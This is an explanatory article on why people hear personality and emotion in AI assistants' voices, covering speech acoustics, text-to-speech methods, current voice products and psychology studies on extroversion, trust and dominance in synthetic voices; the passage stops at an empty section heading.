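# Why people hear personality and emotion in the voices of AI assistants

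## What does a voice convey besides words, and how does a machine produce it?

A voice assistant is a computer system that answers its users in speech. Apple's Siri, added to the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, released in 2014, made such systems familiar. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini now have voice modes that can hold an open-ended conversation. People tend to describe these voices as they would a person, calling them friendly, curt, competent or a bit bored. They do this even though they know a machine is talking and have no face or body to judge from. Psychologists, phoneticians and computer scientists have run experiments on this habit since the 1990s. Most of that work relies on a few terms for the sound of speech and some knowledge of how a computer produces it.

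### One sentence, said twice

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri distinguish what a speaker says from how the speaker says it. All 32 recordings in their experiment contain the same words, "Kids are talking by the door", in versions that range from calm to happy, sad and angry. Actors spoke half of them and software produced the rest. Suppose a woman says the sentence twice, first when she is glad the children have come, and again when she is worn out and wishes they had not. The transcripts would be identical, but phoneticians would find several differences in the sound, most of them in prosody, the melody, rhythm, pace and loudness of speech.

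Pitch is the most familiar of these. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, and the throat, tongue and lips shape the buzz into vowels and consonants. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, or F0, measured in hertz (cycles per second), and listeners hear it as pitch. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), a systematic review of 24 studies, gives an average F0 of 100 to 120 Hz for men, 200 to 240 Hz for women and about 300 Hz for children. Men's vocal folds vibrate more slowly than women's because they are longer and thicker. The woman in the example might average 240 Hz when she is glad and 200 Hz when she is tired.

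Her F0 also moves around that average, and the extent of the movement is her pitch variation. Phoneticians usually measure it in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys, because we hear pitch intervals as frequency ratios. The distance in semitones between two frequencies is 12 × log₂(f₂/f₁). A rise from 100 to 112 Hz and a rise from 200 to 224 Hz are both about two semitones and sound equally large, although the second is twice as large in hertz. In ordinary talk the standard deviation of F0 is very roughly two to four semitones. A voice with much less variation sounds monotone.

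Pace is simpler. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite an estimate that English speakers produce about four to six syllables a second. At that rate, the seven syllables of the example take about 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, plus any pauses. Pauses within one person's turn commonly last a few hundred milliseconds, and the tired speaker may well leave one after "kids".

Loudness is how listeners perceive amplitude, the size of the pressure changes in the air. It is measured in decibels (dB). A conversation heard from a metre away is about 60 dB, and an increase of 10 dB sounds about twice as loud. Experimenters often remove this cue. Bruder and colleagues, for example, set all their clips to the same loudness, so listeners had to rely on other cues.

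The remaining cue is voice quality, the breathiness, roughness or clarity of a voice apart from its pitch and loudness. Describing it takes several measures. A common one is the harmonic-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy in the regular vibration with the energy in the noise around it. A healthy adult holding an "ah" has a ratio of about 20 dB, meaning the vibration has a hundred times as much energy as the noise. Jitter measures tiny irregularities in pitch from one cycle to the next, in per cent, and shimmer measures those in amplitude, in decibels. Cepstral peak prominence, also in decibels, falls as a voice gets breathier, so it would probably be lower in the tired version of the sentence.

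What each of these features does to a listener's impression is a separate question, and the answers are messier than the measurements.

### Rules, recordings and neural networks

To make a computer speak the sentence wearily, its designers need a way to control all of those features at once. Text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into audio, has given them very different amounts of control over the years.

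Rule-based synthesis, or formant synthesis, imitates the vocal anatomy. The program generates a buzz at a chosen F0 and passes it through filters tuned to the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that make "ee" sound different from "ah". Rules written by phoneticians set a value for every feature every few milliseconds. The synthesiser that Stephen Hawking used from the 1980s worked this way. A designer could set F0 to 110 Hz, for example, and control pace, pauses and breathiness just as directly. The speech was intelligible but sounded robotic, because nobody managed to write rules for all the small irregularities of a human voice.

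Concatenative synthesis gave up most of that control for a more natural sound. A company recorded one speaker for many hours and cut the recordings into pieces, many of them shorter than a syllable. For each new sentence, the software searched for the sequence of pieces that best fitted the text and joined smoothly. Siri's early voices were made this way. They resembled a person's voice because they were built from one, but their prosody was limited to what the speaker had done in the studio. If she had read everything in an even, helpful tone, the database contained no weary "door". Designers could still adjust the pitch or pace numerically, but anything beyond a small change distorted the sound. In the earlier studies that Bruder and colleagues survey, listeners consistently rated voices of both these older kinds below human ones and found that they took more effort to follow.

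Neural text-to-speech (TTS) took over in the second half of the 2010s. Engineers train a neural network on large amounts of recorded speech and the matching text until it can produce plausible audio for sentences that no speaker ever recorded. The network learns which vocal features occur together. If tired speakers in the training data are slower, lower and breathier, a tired-sounding output will tend to be all three, even though no one wrote a rule about tiredness.

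Developers can still control many neural systems by number, using SSML, a standard markup language that lets them tag a phrase to be spoken at 80 per cent of normal speed or two semitones higher. Suppliers also began to offer named, ready-made styles. When Bruder and colleagues generated their synthetic clips in December 2022, they picked styles from two suppliers' menus. Murf offered "friendly", "cheerful", "sad" and "angry", while Lovo offered "narrative", "admiration", "tired" and "furious". The labels did not quite match each other or the actors' recordings, so the researchers paired them as closely as they could. Participants often mistook the synthetic voices for human ones.

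Later systems let developers describe the delivery they want in ordinary language. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* describes using such prompts to control style, tone and emotional expression. A developer could write, for example, "say this like a parent at the end of a long day". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* extended control of style, pacing and accent to more than 70 languages.

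To test whether pitch alone makes a voice sound competent, researchers need two recordings that differ only in pitch, which they can produce by setting the pitch numerically. Written descriptions give less control. A request for a "more competent" voice may change pitch, pace, pauses and breathiness together, by amounts nobody chose, and the same request may give a different mixture the next time. Researchers can partly work around this by measuring the output or editing the audio. Still, a finding about one isolated feature does not carry over neatly to an assistant whose designers asked for a "warm and upbeat" voice and accepted the result.

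### Models that work directly in sound

For most of their history, voice assistants have used TTS as the last step in a series. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's own system, which illustrate the designs in use.

The original ChatGPT Voice ran three models in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model (the kind of system behind text chatbots) wrote a reply, and a TTS model read it aloud. OpenAI concedes that this was slow and stilted and that information was lost between the models. For example, once the worn-out woman's sentence was transcribed, the language model had no information about how she sounded, and the TTS model had only the words of the reply to work from.

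Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, took in and generated audio within a single model. Such a model can use the user's tone as well as the words, and it can generate sounds that are hard to write as text, such as laughter, a hesitation or a sudden drop to a whisper. Turn-taking remained rigid, however. Uberti and Malkani, two engineers at OpenAI, explain that turn-based systems relied on a tiny separate model, a turn detector, to guess when the user had finished. If it guessed too early, the system cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the answer came late. Because the guess depended on silence, the detector could treat a pause for thought as the end of a turn.

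GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it takes in and produces sound at the same time. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, stay silent, interrupt or call another program. It says "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. When a question needs a search or longer reasoning, it passes the job to a stronger text model while keeping the conversation going. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-tutoring company, had almost 80 per cent fewer interruptions of its learners than with turn-based systems. This is one customer's early result, published on a sales page, though one would expect the design to reduce interruptions.

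Developers steer this model with written instructions rather than by entering a pitch such as 110 Hz. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they shape tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

### The main assistants at the end of 2026

In July, OpenAI counted more than 150 million people a week speaking to ChatGPT, either in conversation or to dictate text. ChatGPT offers nine preset voices.

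Google replaced its voice model on 2 December. The new model takes 0.39 seconds to make its first sound, less than a third of the previous version's delay (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*) and close to the roughly 0.2 seconds people typically leave between turns in conversation. The Gemini app is also getting voices with local accents from six countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, and Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, advertise more than 2,000 voices in all for developers to build with. Google had already said in 2025 that Gemini Live would take account of a user's intonation, rhythm and pitch, and might use a calmer voice to answer someone who sounded stressed (9to5Google, *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android*).

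Users of Apple's new Siri AI can pick a voice and adjust its "expressivity" and pace, according to Apple's page about it. In the test version that reached users in July, each slider had five positions, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 3 lets users fine-tune how Siri sounds*. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reports that by August the sliders worked on seven American and four British voices, and only on recent, powerful devices. The pace setting changed talking speed, and the expressivity setting changed emphasis. Only pace corresponds to a single acoustic feature, since emphasis involves pitch, loudness and timing together.

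Hively (2026) noted in October, in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, that Amazon's current assistant, Alexa+, is free to all Prime members. Amazon offers four "personality styles" for it, called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Each style has its own settings on five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Amazon's "expressiveness" runs from concise to verbose, so it concerns how much Alexa+ says, whereas Apple's "expressivity" concerns how Siri sounds. Most of the other dimensions also mainly concern wording, and users choose one of eight voices separately. A user who finds Alexa+ sweet may therefore be responding to the script, the voice or both. Some experiments hold the words constant to separate these effects.

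### Hearing a trait and believing in it

Amazon calls Alexa+ "she" and, in its publicity, compares talking to it with "engaging with an insightful friend". This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics such as personality, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People do this to pets and cars without any prompting from marketing, and Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues treat it as a natural tendency that extends to robots, virtual assistants and chatbots.

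Hearing cheerfulness in a voice can mean recognizing that it sounds cheerful, as one hears sadness in a piece of music, or believing that the system has a cheerful disposition or is in a good mood. A person can easily do the first without the second. Bruder and colleagues used recordings of actors performing, so a listener who ticked "angry" for an angry-sounding voice correctly identified the emotion it expressed, but would have been wrong to conclude that the actor was angry. Likewise, a synthetic voice can express an emotion whether or not the machine feels anything.

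Rating scales do not always separate the sound of a voice from the person a listener imagines behind it. Bruder and colleagues asked "How does this voice sound?", which is a question about the audio. They also asked how much participants would like to interact with "this person", about both the synthetic and the human voices, before raising the possibility that a computer had generated some of them. A high score on the second question could mean that a participant liked the sound or had pictured somebody behind it.

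## Do people give a personality to a voice they know is artificial?

Yes, at least in the sense that people rate one synthetic voice as more outgoing than another when only their settings differ. Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee showed this in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (2001). Unlike Bruder and colleagues, they told participants beforehand that a computer was generating the speech. They also found that people like a machine better when its apparent personality resembles their own, though later tests of this have given mixed results.

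### Book reviews from an extrovert and an introvert

Nass and Lee studied extroversion, a trait on which talkative, assertive people score high and quiet, reserved people score low. They chose 72 students who were either very extroverted or very introverted. The students used a book-selling website where a synthetic voice read reviews aloud. Half of each group heard a voice designed to sound extroverted, and the other half heard one designed to sound introverted.

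| Setting | "Extrovert" voice | "Introvert" voice |
|---|---|---|
| Average F0 | 140 Hz | 84 Hz |
| F0 range | 40 Hz | 16 Hz |
| Pace | 216 words a minute | 184 words a minute |
| Loudness | louder | quieter |

The average pitches of the two voices are about nine semitones apart, one low for a man and the other rather high. Their pitch ranges differ less in semitones than in hertz. If each range is centred on the voice's average, the extrovert voice spanned about five semitones and the introvert voice a little more than three.

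The students rated the extrovert voice as more extroverted, giving it an average of 4.86 on a 10-point scale, compared with 3.34 for the introvert voice. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so even the "extrovert" came across as a bit reserved. A sceptic could say that the students found one robotic voice less flat than the other and reported that on the scale they were given.

The students' preferences are harder to explain away. Nass and Lee found that students preferred the voice that matched their own personality, whether extroverted or introverted. This fits what social psychologists call similarity-attraction, the tendency to like people who resemble oneself. With a matching voice, students also found the reviews more credible, thought better of the reviewer and were more inclined to buy the books. The higher opinion of the reviewer is strange, because the reviewer had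 no part in choosing the pitch or pace of the software that read the review.

Each group preferred a different voice, so audio quality alone cannot explain the result. If everyone had preferred the extrovert voice, the obvious explanation would be that it was easier to listen to. The preferences are therefore better evidence that people gave the voices a personality than the 1.5-point difference in the extroversion ratings.

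Still, Nass and Lee changed four cues at once, so nobody can tell from their data whether loudness alone produced the effect or whether pitch contributed at all. They also left out everyone with a middling score, which makes an effect easier to detect but provides little evidence about ordinary users, most of whom are neither very extroverted nor very introverted. The 72 students were split among four combinations of listener and voice, so each combination had only about 18 people.

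### When the voice and the words disagree

Words also convey personality, and an assistant's script can suit its voice or clash with it. In their second experiment, Nass and Lee recruited 80 students and used an auction website, varying the wording of the item descriptions as well as the voice that read them. Extroverted descriptions were more forceful and enthusiastic, while introverted ones were more restrained. Either voice could read either kind of description.

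The students again preferred a voice like themselves. They also gave better ratings when the voice matched the wording. Nass and Lee called this consistency-attraction, meaning that people like someone whose signals fit together. It applied whatever the listener's personality. An introvert might not like the loud, fast voice, but would like it even less when it read a subdued description.

The finding is relevant to current products because an Alexa+ user can easily pair a Sassy script with a placid voice. It is unclear whether users would mind, since the study had only 80 students, or about ten for each of the eight combinations of listener, voice and text. A mismatch may also be irritating for reasons unrelated to personality, just as it would be irritating to hear a newsreader announce a lottery win in a mournful tone.

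Nass and Lee considered and rejected the possibility that students simply preferred voices that sounded like their own. Extroverts tend to talk loudly, so an extroverted student may have liked a voice similar to hers without hearing any personality in it. Nass and Lee had published an earlier version of the work in 2000, and Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, summarise its result as depending on the listener's personality rather than the listener's own voice. Similarity of pitch is an especially unlikely explanation because both voices were pitched well below most women's. An introverted woman who preferred the 84 Hz voice would have been choosing the one further from her own.

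The second experiment also provides indirect evidence. Wording has no pitch or loudness, so if listeners noticed that a description did not suit the voice reading it, they must have heard something in the voice that they could compare with the words. "Personality" is a reasonable name for that, although "energy" might do just as well.

None of this required the students to believe that the computer had a character. Nass and Lee took their results as support for the theory that people apply social rules to computers without thinking of them as people.

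### Vaccine misinformation from a matching voice

More than twenty years later, Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023), at Penn State and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, tested matching in a setting where trust could do harm. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, a voice assistant gave 401 people false information about COVID-19.

Participants first reported how extroverted they were and whether they had been vaccinated. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups. The control group got an extroverted or introverted assistant at random, and the second group chose from five voices. The researchers told the third group that they would get an assistant tailored to their personality, but assigned those voices at random too, so that they could separate the effect of believing in a match from the effect of having one. Everyone heard the assistant introduce itself, rated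 it, and then played clips in which it gave false answers to questions such as "Who should NOT get the COVID-19 vaccine?" Participants then gave more ratings and answered questions about vaccines. Finally, the researchers told them that the information had been false.

Only half of Nass and Lee's pattern reappeared. Extroverts appreciated an extroverted assistant, but introverts had no particular preference. People who had not chosen their assistant's voice generally preferred an extroverted one. If most people like a lively assistant, similarity may explain little of the extroverts' preference.

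Perceived similarity mattered more than actual similarity. According to Penn State's announcement, which Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* reprints, people who thought the assistant's personality resembled theirs rated it as more socially and intellectually attractive and more trustworthy, whether or not they were right. The link between perceived similarity and credibility was stronger among those who had picked the voice themselves. A sense of similarity may lead people to trust an assistant, or people who already like an assistant may be quicker to see themselves in it.

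In the result that made the news, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants (38 per cent) said after hearing the misinformation that they would get vaccinated, according to the announcement from NJIT, the lead author's university. Twenty-five of those 41 had heard an assistant with a personality similar to theirs. Half of the unvaccinated participants in this "personality-matched" condition changed their minds. In its own summary, Neuroscience News wrongly credited the whole 38 per cent to similar voices, though 16 of the 41 had no such match.

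These figures are consistent if 50 of the 108 people heard a similar voice. In that case, 25 of those 50 changed their minds, compared with 16 of the 58 (28 per cent) who heard a dissimilar voice. That breakdown is an inference, and the "matched" condition may have meant something narrower. Even if it is right, the groups are small, and the gap could be much smaller if the study were repeated.

S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author, suggested that people listen more carefully to an assistant that resembles them and so notice when it is trying to persuade them. He also said that the team had instead expected a similar voice to make misinformation more believable, and he called for a replication before anyone applied the finding. That caution seems right, because the explanation was proposed after a surprising result and needs its own test. The explanation also fits poorly with the ratings, in which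 people who felt similar to the assistant trusted it more.

A more basic problem with "changed their minds" is that participants had reported whether they were vaccinated, but some of the unvaccinated may have been undecided or already planning to get the vaccine. All three groups heard misinformation, so we can't tell how many would have said yes after hearing accurate answers or none at all. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a matching voice automatically makes falsehoods persuasive, but much less reason to think that it protects people from them.

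### Is an extrovert's voice high or low?

Nass and Lee gave their extroverted voice the higher pitch. Penn State and NJIT contradict each other about the pitch of the extroverted assistants in their joint study. Penn State describes them as louder, faster and lower in pitch, while NJIT describes them as higher in pitch. Neither university's announcement gives a figure in hertz. NJIT's version is perhaps more likely to be right, because it matches Nass and Lee's design and comes from the lead author's institution.

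Nass and Lee drew their vocal cues partly from *Personality inference from voice quality* (Scherer, 1978), whose data offer only weak support for the idea that extroverted people have high voices. Scherer recorded 24 American men in mock jury discussions and had three acquaintances of each man rate his personality. He then cut up and shuffled the recordings until the words were unintelligible, and asked nine women to judge the speakers from the altered recordings.

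Listeners' judgements of extroversion agreed moderately with the acquaintances' ratings, with a correlation of 0.41 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Vocal effort was the cue that best fitted both sets of ratings, with extroverts speaking more forcefully. Listeners were also slightly more likely to judge high-sounding voices as extroverted, but with 24 speakers, that correlation of 0.29 could easily be chance. Scherer's shuffling of the recordings also removed most of the intonation, pauses and rhythm, so he could conclude little about their effects.

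Larger studies of human speakers have since linked extroversion to a lower pitch or found no link. Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?*, found that among 2,217 people, men and women with lower voices described themselves as more extroverted and dominant. Ostermann, Stern and Penke (2025), in *Does pitch make for an extraverted voice?*, point out that this study and most earlier ones used recordings of people reading set texts or talking alone, which gives speakers little opportunity to show extroversion.

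In one study, groups of same-gender strangers wore headset microphones and had ten minutes to agree on how to rank the characters in a moral dilemma. Among the 448 speakers, extroversion had no detectable link with average pitch. The researchers concluded from a further test that any difference was smaller than the roughly 4 Hz a listener could notice. Extroverts varied their pitch more and were louder on some measures, but both effects were small.

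Ostermann and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the conflicting results. Speaking louder tends to raise the pitch, because the speaker pushes more air past the vocal folds. An extrovert may speak in a low voice when reading calmly into a microphone, but will speak at a higher pitch when trying to be heard in a group. Scherer's listeners seem to have conflated loudness and pitch, since they heard the more forceful voices as higher.

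A synthesiser has no lungs, so its designers can set its loudness and pitch independently. Three of Nass and Lee's four settings have at least some support from real extroverts, who are louder, vary their pitch more and, according to earlier work that Ostermann and colleagues cite, talk faster. The fourth, average pitch, is doubtful. It might have added nothing to the students' impression in 2001, or even worked against the other three. The doubt is greater if "extrovert" is meant to include being dominant, because Shiramizu and colleagues (2022), in *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*, found that synthetic voices sound more dominant at a lower pitch.

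### Copying real extroverts

Researchers can avoid relying on an uncertain method by cloning the voices of people whose personalities are known. Researchers at Georgia Tech did this for two studies published in 2026, using the same four voices in both.

Hackney, Zangari and colleagues asked 346 people online to fill in a short personality questionnaire and invited them to record themselves. Only 13 did, and 11 of the recordings were usable. The researchers chose the most and least extroverted men and the most and least extroverted women from this group, and cloned their four voices with ElevenLabs software on identical settings. Each cloned voice read a passage about job burnout, which took nearly five minutes. Each of 388 computing students listened to either the two female clones or the two male clones.

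The students clearly told the two female voices apart on extroversion, but not the two male voices, even though the men's own scores were as far apart as the questionnaire allowed and the women's were somewhat closer. The introverted man's noticeable Southern accent may have made the difference harder to hear. These two men may also not sound as introverted or extroverted as they are. With only one speaker in each category, we can't tell whether the result reflects a difference between men and women or between these four individuals.

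The researchers also compared how extroverted the students were with how extroverted they thought the first voice was. More extroverted students tended very slightly to rate the voice as more extroverted (a correlation of 0.12), but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Among male students alone, the correlation was 0.15 and remained significant. The tendency disappeared with the second voice, which students seemed to judge against the first. If people do project their own personality onto an unfamiliar voice, some of the perceived similarity in Snyder and colleagues' experiment may have come from the listeners rather than the assistant, though an effect this small would not explain much of it.

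Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) tested liking directly in a follow-up, *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*. They played the voices to 146 students and analysed each student's ratings of the first voice they heard. The extroverted woman's clone scored 3.35 out of 5 for likeability, against 2.79 for the introverted woman's, and students also found the extroverted clone livelier. The two male voices scored 3.11 and 2.99, a difference too small to tell which was liked more.

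Students did not prefer voices with personalities similar to their own. Extroverted students liked the extroverted voices no more than introverted students did. More extroverted students tended to like the introverted voices more (a correlation of 0.28), the reverse of what Nass and Lee found. The researchers had not predicted this result and describe it as exploratory.

The study did not find similarity-attraction, but this is weaker evidence against the effect than it first appears. People can prefer a voice for sharing their personality only if they hear that personality in it, and the first study had shown that students did not hear it in the male voices, which made up almost half of the test. Only 77 students heard a female voice first, and unlike Nass and Lee's students, they had not been selected for extreme scores. Listening to a five-minute lecture on burnout is also very different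 from asking an assistant for help. Hackney and colleagues suggest that a voice's fit with its topic may matter more than its fit with the user. That could be true, but this experiment cannot test it because all four voices read the same passage.

Other studies that matched an assistant's personality to the user's also disagree. Braun and colleagues (2019), as summarized by Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, found that drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. That result may depend on the assistant's wording as well as its sound. Maxim and colleagues (2023) matched the vocal extroversion of a virtual human that offered mental-health support to the user's. They found no benefit from matching, and users' own extroversion was the main influence on their ratings.

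The Georgia Tech follow-up had a similar result. Students who described themselves as more agreeable rated the voices as more likeable and more intelligent. These links held up best after statistical correction, and they were unrelated to which voice a student heard. Hackney and colleagues think this may reflect a known tendency of agreeable people to rate anything kindly.

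## Which traits do listeners hear, and how far do they agree?

People hear many traits in a voice besides extroversion. They may call it trustworthy, bossy, caring, clever or weird, but many of these judgements overlap. Voices rated as trustworthy are usually rated as likeable too, and psychologists have found that two dimensions account for most of the differences between voices in these ratings. One is valence, or how well-meaning the speaker seems, and the other is dominance, or how forceful the speaker seems. Both come from averaging many people's ratings, which hides a lot of disagreement between listeners.

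### Ten traits from one "hello"

For *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) recorded 64 Scottish students, half of them men, reading a passage that included a telephone conversation. They extracted the word "hello", which lasted about 0.4 seconds, and set all the clips to the same loudness. Another 320 people rated the voices online on a nine-point scale. Each person judged only one of ten traits, such as warmth, aggressiveness or competence, so that their rating of one trait wouldn't influence their rating of another.

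This gave every voice ten average scores. The researchers used principal component analysis to find out how many distinct impressions these scores reflected. The method replaces correlated scores with a smaller set of combined scores, called components. It first finds the weighted sum of the traits that captures as much of the variation between voices as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A trait's loading is its correlation with a component. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the trait and the component measure almost the same thing.

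McAleer and colleagues analysed men's and women's voices separately and left out the ratings of masculinity and femininity. For each sex, two components accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the other eight traits. Likeability, trustworthiness and warmth all loaded above 0.9 on the first component, which the researchers identified with valence. Dominance loaded highest on the second.

Principal component analysis can only summarise the traits that researchers put into it. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that a trait they didn't ask about could matter more, but note that studies in which people chose their own descriptions found similar dimensions. The pattern also extends beyond Scottish English. In *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages*, Baus, McAleer and colleagues (2019) found comparable dimensions when Spanish listeners judged people saying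 "hola" and "hello".

### The same dimensions in synthetic voices

In *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*, Shiramizu and colleagues repeated the exercise with computer-generated speech. They collected 46 synthetic voices, 17 male and 29 female, from online platforms and speech companies. Each voice said "Father, See, Bet, Note, Boot", which took about three and a half seconds. Just over 500 people took part, and each rated all 46 voices on one of 17 traits, so each trait had about 30 raters.

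Two components again accounted for most of the variation, valence for 45 per cent and dominance for 29 per cent. The total of 74 per cent is lower than McAleer and colleagues' 88 per cent, but the list of traits was twice as long and included some, such as sounding unhappy, that fitted neither component well. The table gives the loadings of six traits that both teams measured.

| Trait | Men's "hello" (valence / dominance) | Women's "hello" (valence / dominance) | Synthetic voices (valence / dominance) |
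|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.92 / −0.05 | 0.96 / −0.15 | 0.94 / −0.18 |
| Competence | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.19 |
| Confidence | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.30 |
| Attractiveness | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.74 / −0.45 | 0.90 / −0.16 |
| Dominance | 0.15 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.87 |
| Aggressiveness | −0.74 / 0.61 | −0.52 / 0.76 | −0.14 / 0.87 |

In the same study, lower-pitched voices sounded much more dominant, and pitch explained 74 per cent of the variation in dominance. Pitch had no reliable relationship with valence.

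Some of that 74 per cent probably reflects the difference between male and female voices. The analysis combined the two, and masculinity and femininity loaded on the dominance component almost as strongly as dominance itself, at 0.85 and −0.83. But when the researchers analysed male and female voices separately, lower voices still sounded more dominant in each group. The pattern was less consistent in McAleer and colleagues' recordings of human voices, where men with lower voices sounded more dominant, but so did women with higher voices. The acoustic measures explained only 27 per cent of the variation in how dominant the women sounded, and the researchers advise caution about the result for women.

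In their second study, Shiramizu and colleagues isolated pitch by taking recordings of voices reading a sentence about rainbows and making a higher and a lower version of each. The higher versions averaged 185 Hz and the lower ones 142 Hz, a gap of about four and a half semitones. Each of 160 new participants rated all 92 recordings for dominance, aggressiveness, trustworthiness or competence.

Lowering the pitch raised rated dominance by about half a point on a seven-point scale and aggressiveness by about a fifth of a point. It had no statistically significant effect on trustworthiness or competence. Since everything else about the voice stayed nearly the same, this is good evidence that pitch affects how dominant a voice sounds. The evidence that pitch has no effect on trust is weaker, because the higher-pitched versions scored 0.2 points better for trustworthiness, with a standard error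 of about the same size. The data are therefore compatible with a real advantage of up to half a point.

Synthetic voices may score differently from human ones on these dimensions. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) had 50 people rate 40 human voices and 40 from ElevenLabs' voice-design tool, before telling them that any were artificial. On a 100-point scale, the synthetic voices averaged 58 for dominance and the human ones 40. For trustworthiness, the averages were 58 and 54. Clones of the same human speakers, played to a second group, also sounded more dominant than the originals, but only by about five points. The human speakers were young people reading set sentences, and they may simply have sounded less assured than voices that ElevenLabs designed for work such as narration and advertising.

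### Where competence fits

Social psychologists use a similar pair of dimensions, warmth and competence, to describe how people see social groups. Warmth is whether a group seems to mean well, and competence is whether it seems able to act on its intentions. McAleer and colleagues treat this pair as roughly equivalent to valence and dominance. On that view, a listener first judges whether a stranger is a friend or a foe, and then how able the stranger is to help or harm them.

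Warmth corresponds to valence reasonably well, but competence doesn't correspond to dominance, at least in synthetic speech. In Shiramizu and colleagues' first study, competence loaded 0.94 on valence and only 0.19 on dominance. Voices that sounded competent nearly always sounded trustworthy too, even though different people rated the two traits. Competence was split between the dimensions only for men saying "hello". The dominance component in these studies has more to do with being able to push people around than with getting things right, which may explain the mismatch.

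Valence in synthetic voices may also partly reflect how well the software worked. Weirdness had a loading of −0.83 on valence, so voices that sounded weird also tended to sound untrustworthy, unintelligent and irresponsible. If a synthesiser garbles a vowel or gets the timing wrong, listeners may rate the voice lower on every desirable trait. Shiramizu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their failure to predict valence from pitch or formants.

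Caring was the main exception to this division, because it rose with valence (0.64) but fell with dominance (−0.59). A designer who wants an assistant to sound caring may therefore need to make it sound less forceful, though forcefulness seems to matter little to whether it sounds competent.

### Thirty listeners and two listeners

Shiramizu and colleagues used a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to justify treating each voice's average rating as meaningful. For trustworthiness, alpha was 0.869, which researchers conventionally count as high. Alpha measures how reliable the average of the 30 listeners' ratings is, and that average can be reliable even if the listeners agree very little about which voices sound trustworthy.

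The relationship is easy to write down. If *k* people rate the same voices, and the ratings of any two of them have an average correlation of *r*, then

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This version of the formula assumes that everyone spreads their ratings over the scale to about the same extent, so the results are approximate. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α)

For trustworthiness, the typical correlation between two individual listeners is low, at *r* = 0.869 / (30 − 29 × 0.869), or about 0.18. It is about 0.29 for competence (alpha = 0.926) and about 0.39 for dominance (alpha = 0.951). Listeners agreed strongly only on the most obvious characteristics, such as femininity, for which the correlation was about 0.79.

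Suppose two people hear the same pair of voices and say which sounds more trustworthy. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means they will choose the same voice about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For dominance, the figure is about 63 per cent. But if two separate groups of 30 people average their trustworthiness ratings, the groups will choose the same voice about 84 per cent of the time, because averaging cancels out most of the individual differences.

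With the same correlation of 0.18, alpha would be 0.52 for five raters and 0.96 for a hundred. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticised research on faces for this reason, warning that alpha grows with the number of raters even when their agreement is fixed. The same problem affects research on human voices. McAleer and colleagues report alphas of 0.93 for trustworthiness and 0.88 for dominance, each from 28 raters, which correspond to correlations of about 0.32 and 0.21. Their raters agreed more about trustworthiness than dominance, the reverse of the result for synthetic voices, so people don't seem to agree more about dominance in general.

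A low correlation between two people's ratings could mean that they have different tastes, or that both are answering more or less at random. Researchers can tell which by having everyone rate each voice twice. If one listener marks a husky voice as trustworthy both times and another marks it as untrustworthy both times, the difference is stable. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) used this method with 156 human voices. For traits such as trustworthiness and friendliness, stable personal differences affected ratings about as much as shared judgements did.

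Lavan and Sutherland's second experiment used clips of minor celebrities talking naturally in interviews, which are closer to how an assistant sounds than a studio greeting is. Personal taste outweighed shared judgement for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness, and shared judgement was clearly stronger only for gender. The ratings were also noisy, and people were less consistent about voices than about faces. The experiment did not test synthetic voices, but there is no obvious reason personal taste would matter less for synthetic ones.

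The average rating is still useful to a company choosing one default voice for millions of people, but it is a limited guide to how any particular user will hear that voice. With the correlation of 0.18 for trustworthiness, one person would agree with a very large group about which of two voices sounds more trustworthy about 64 per cent of the time. That seems a decent reason to let people choose.

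### Agreeing isn't the same as being right

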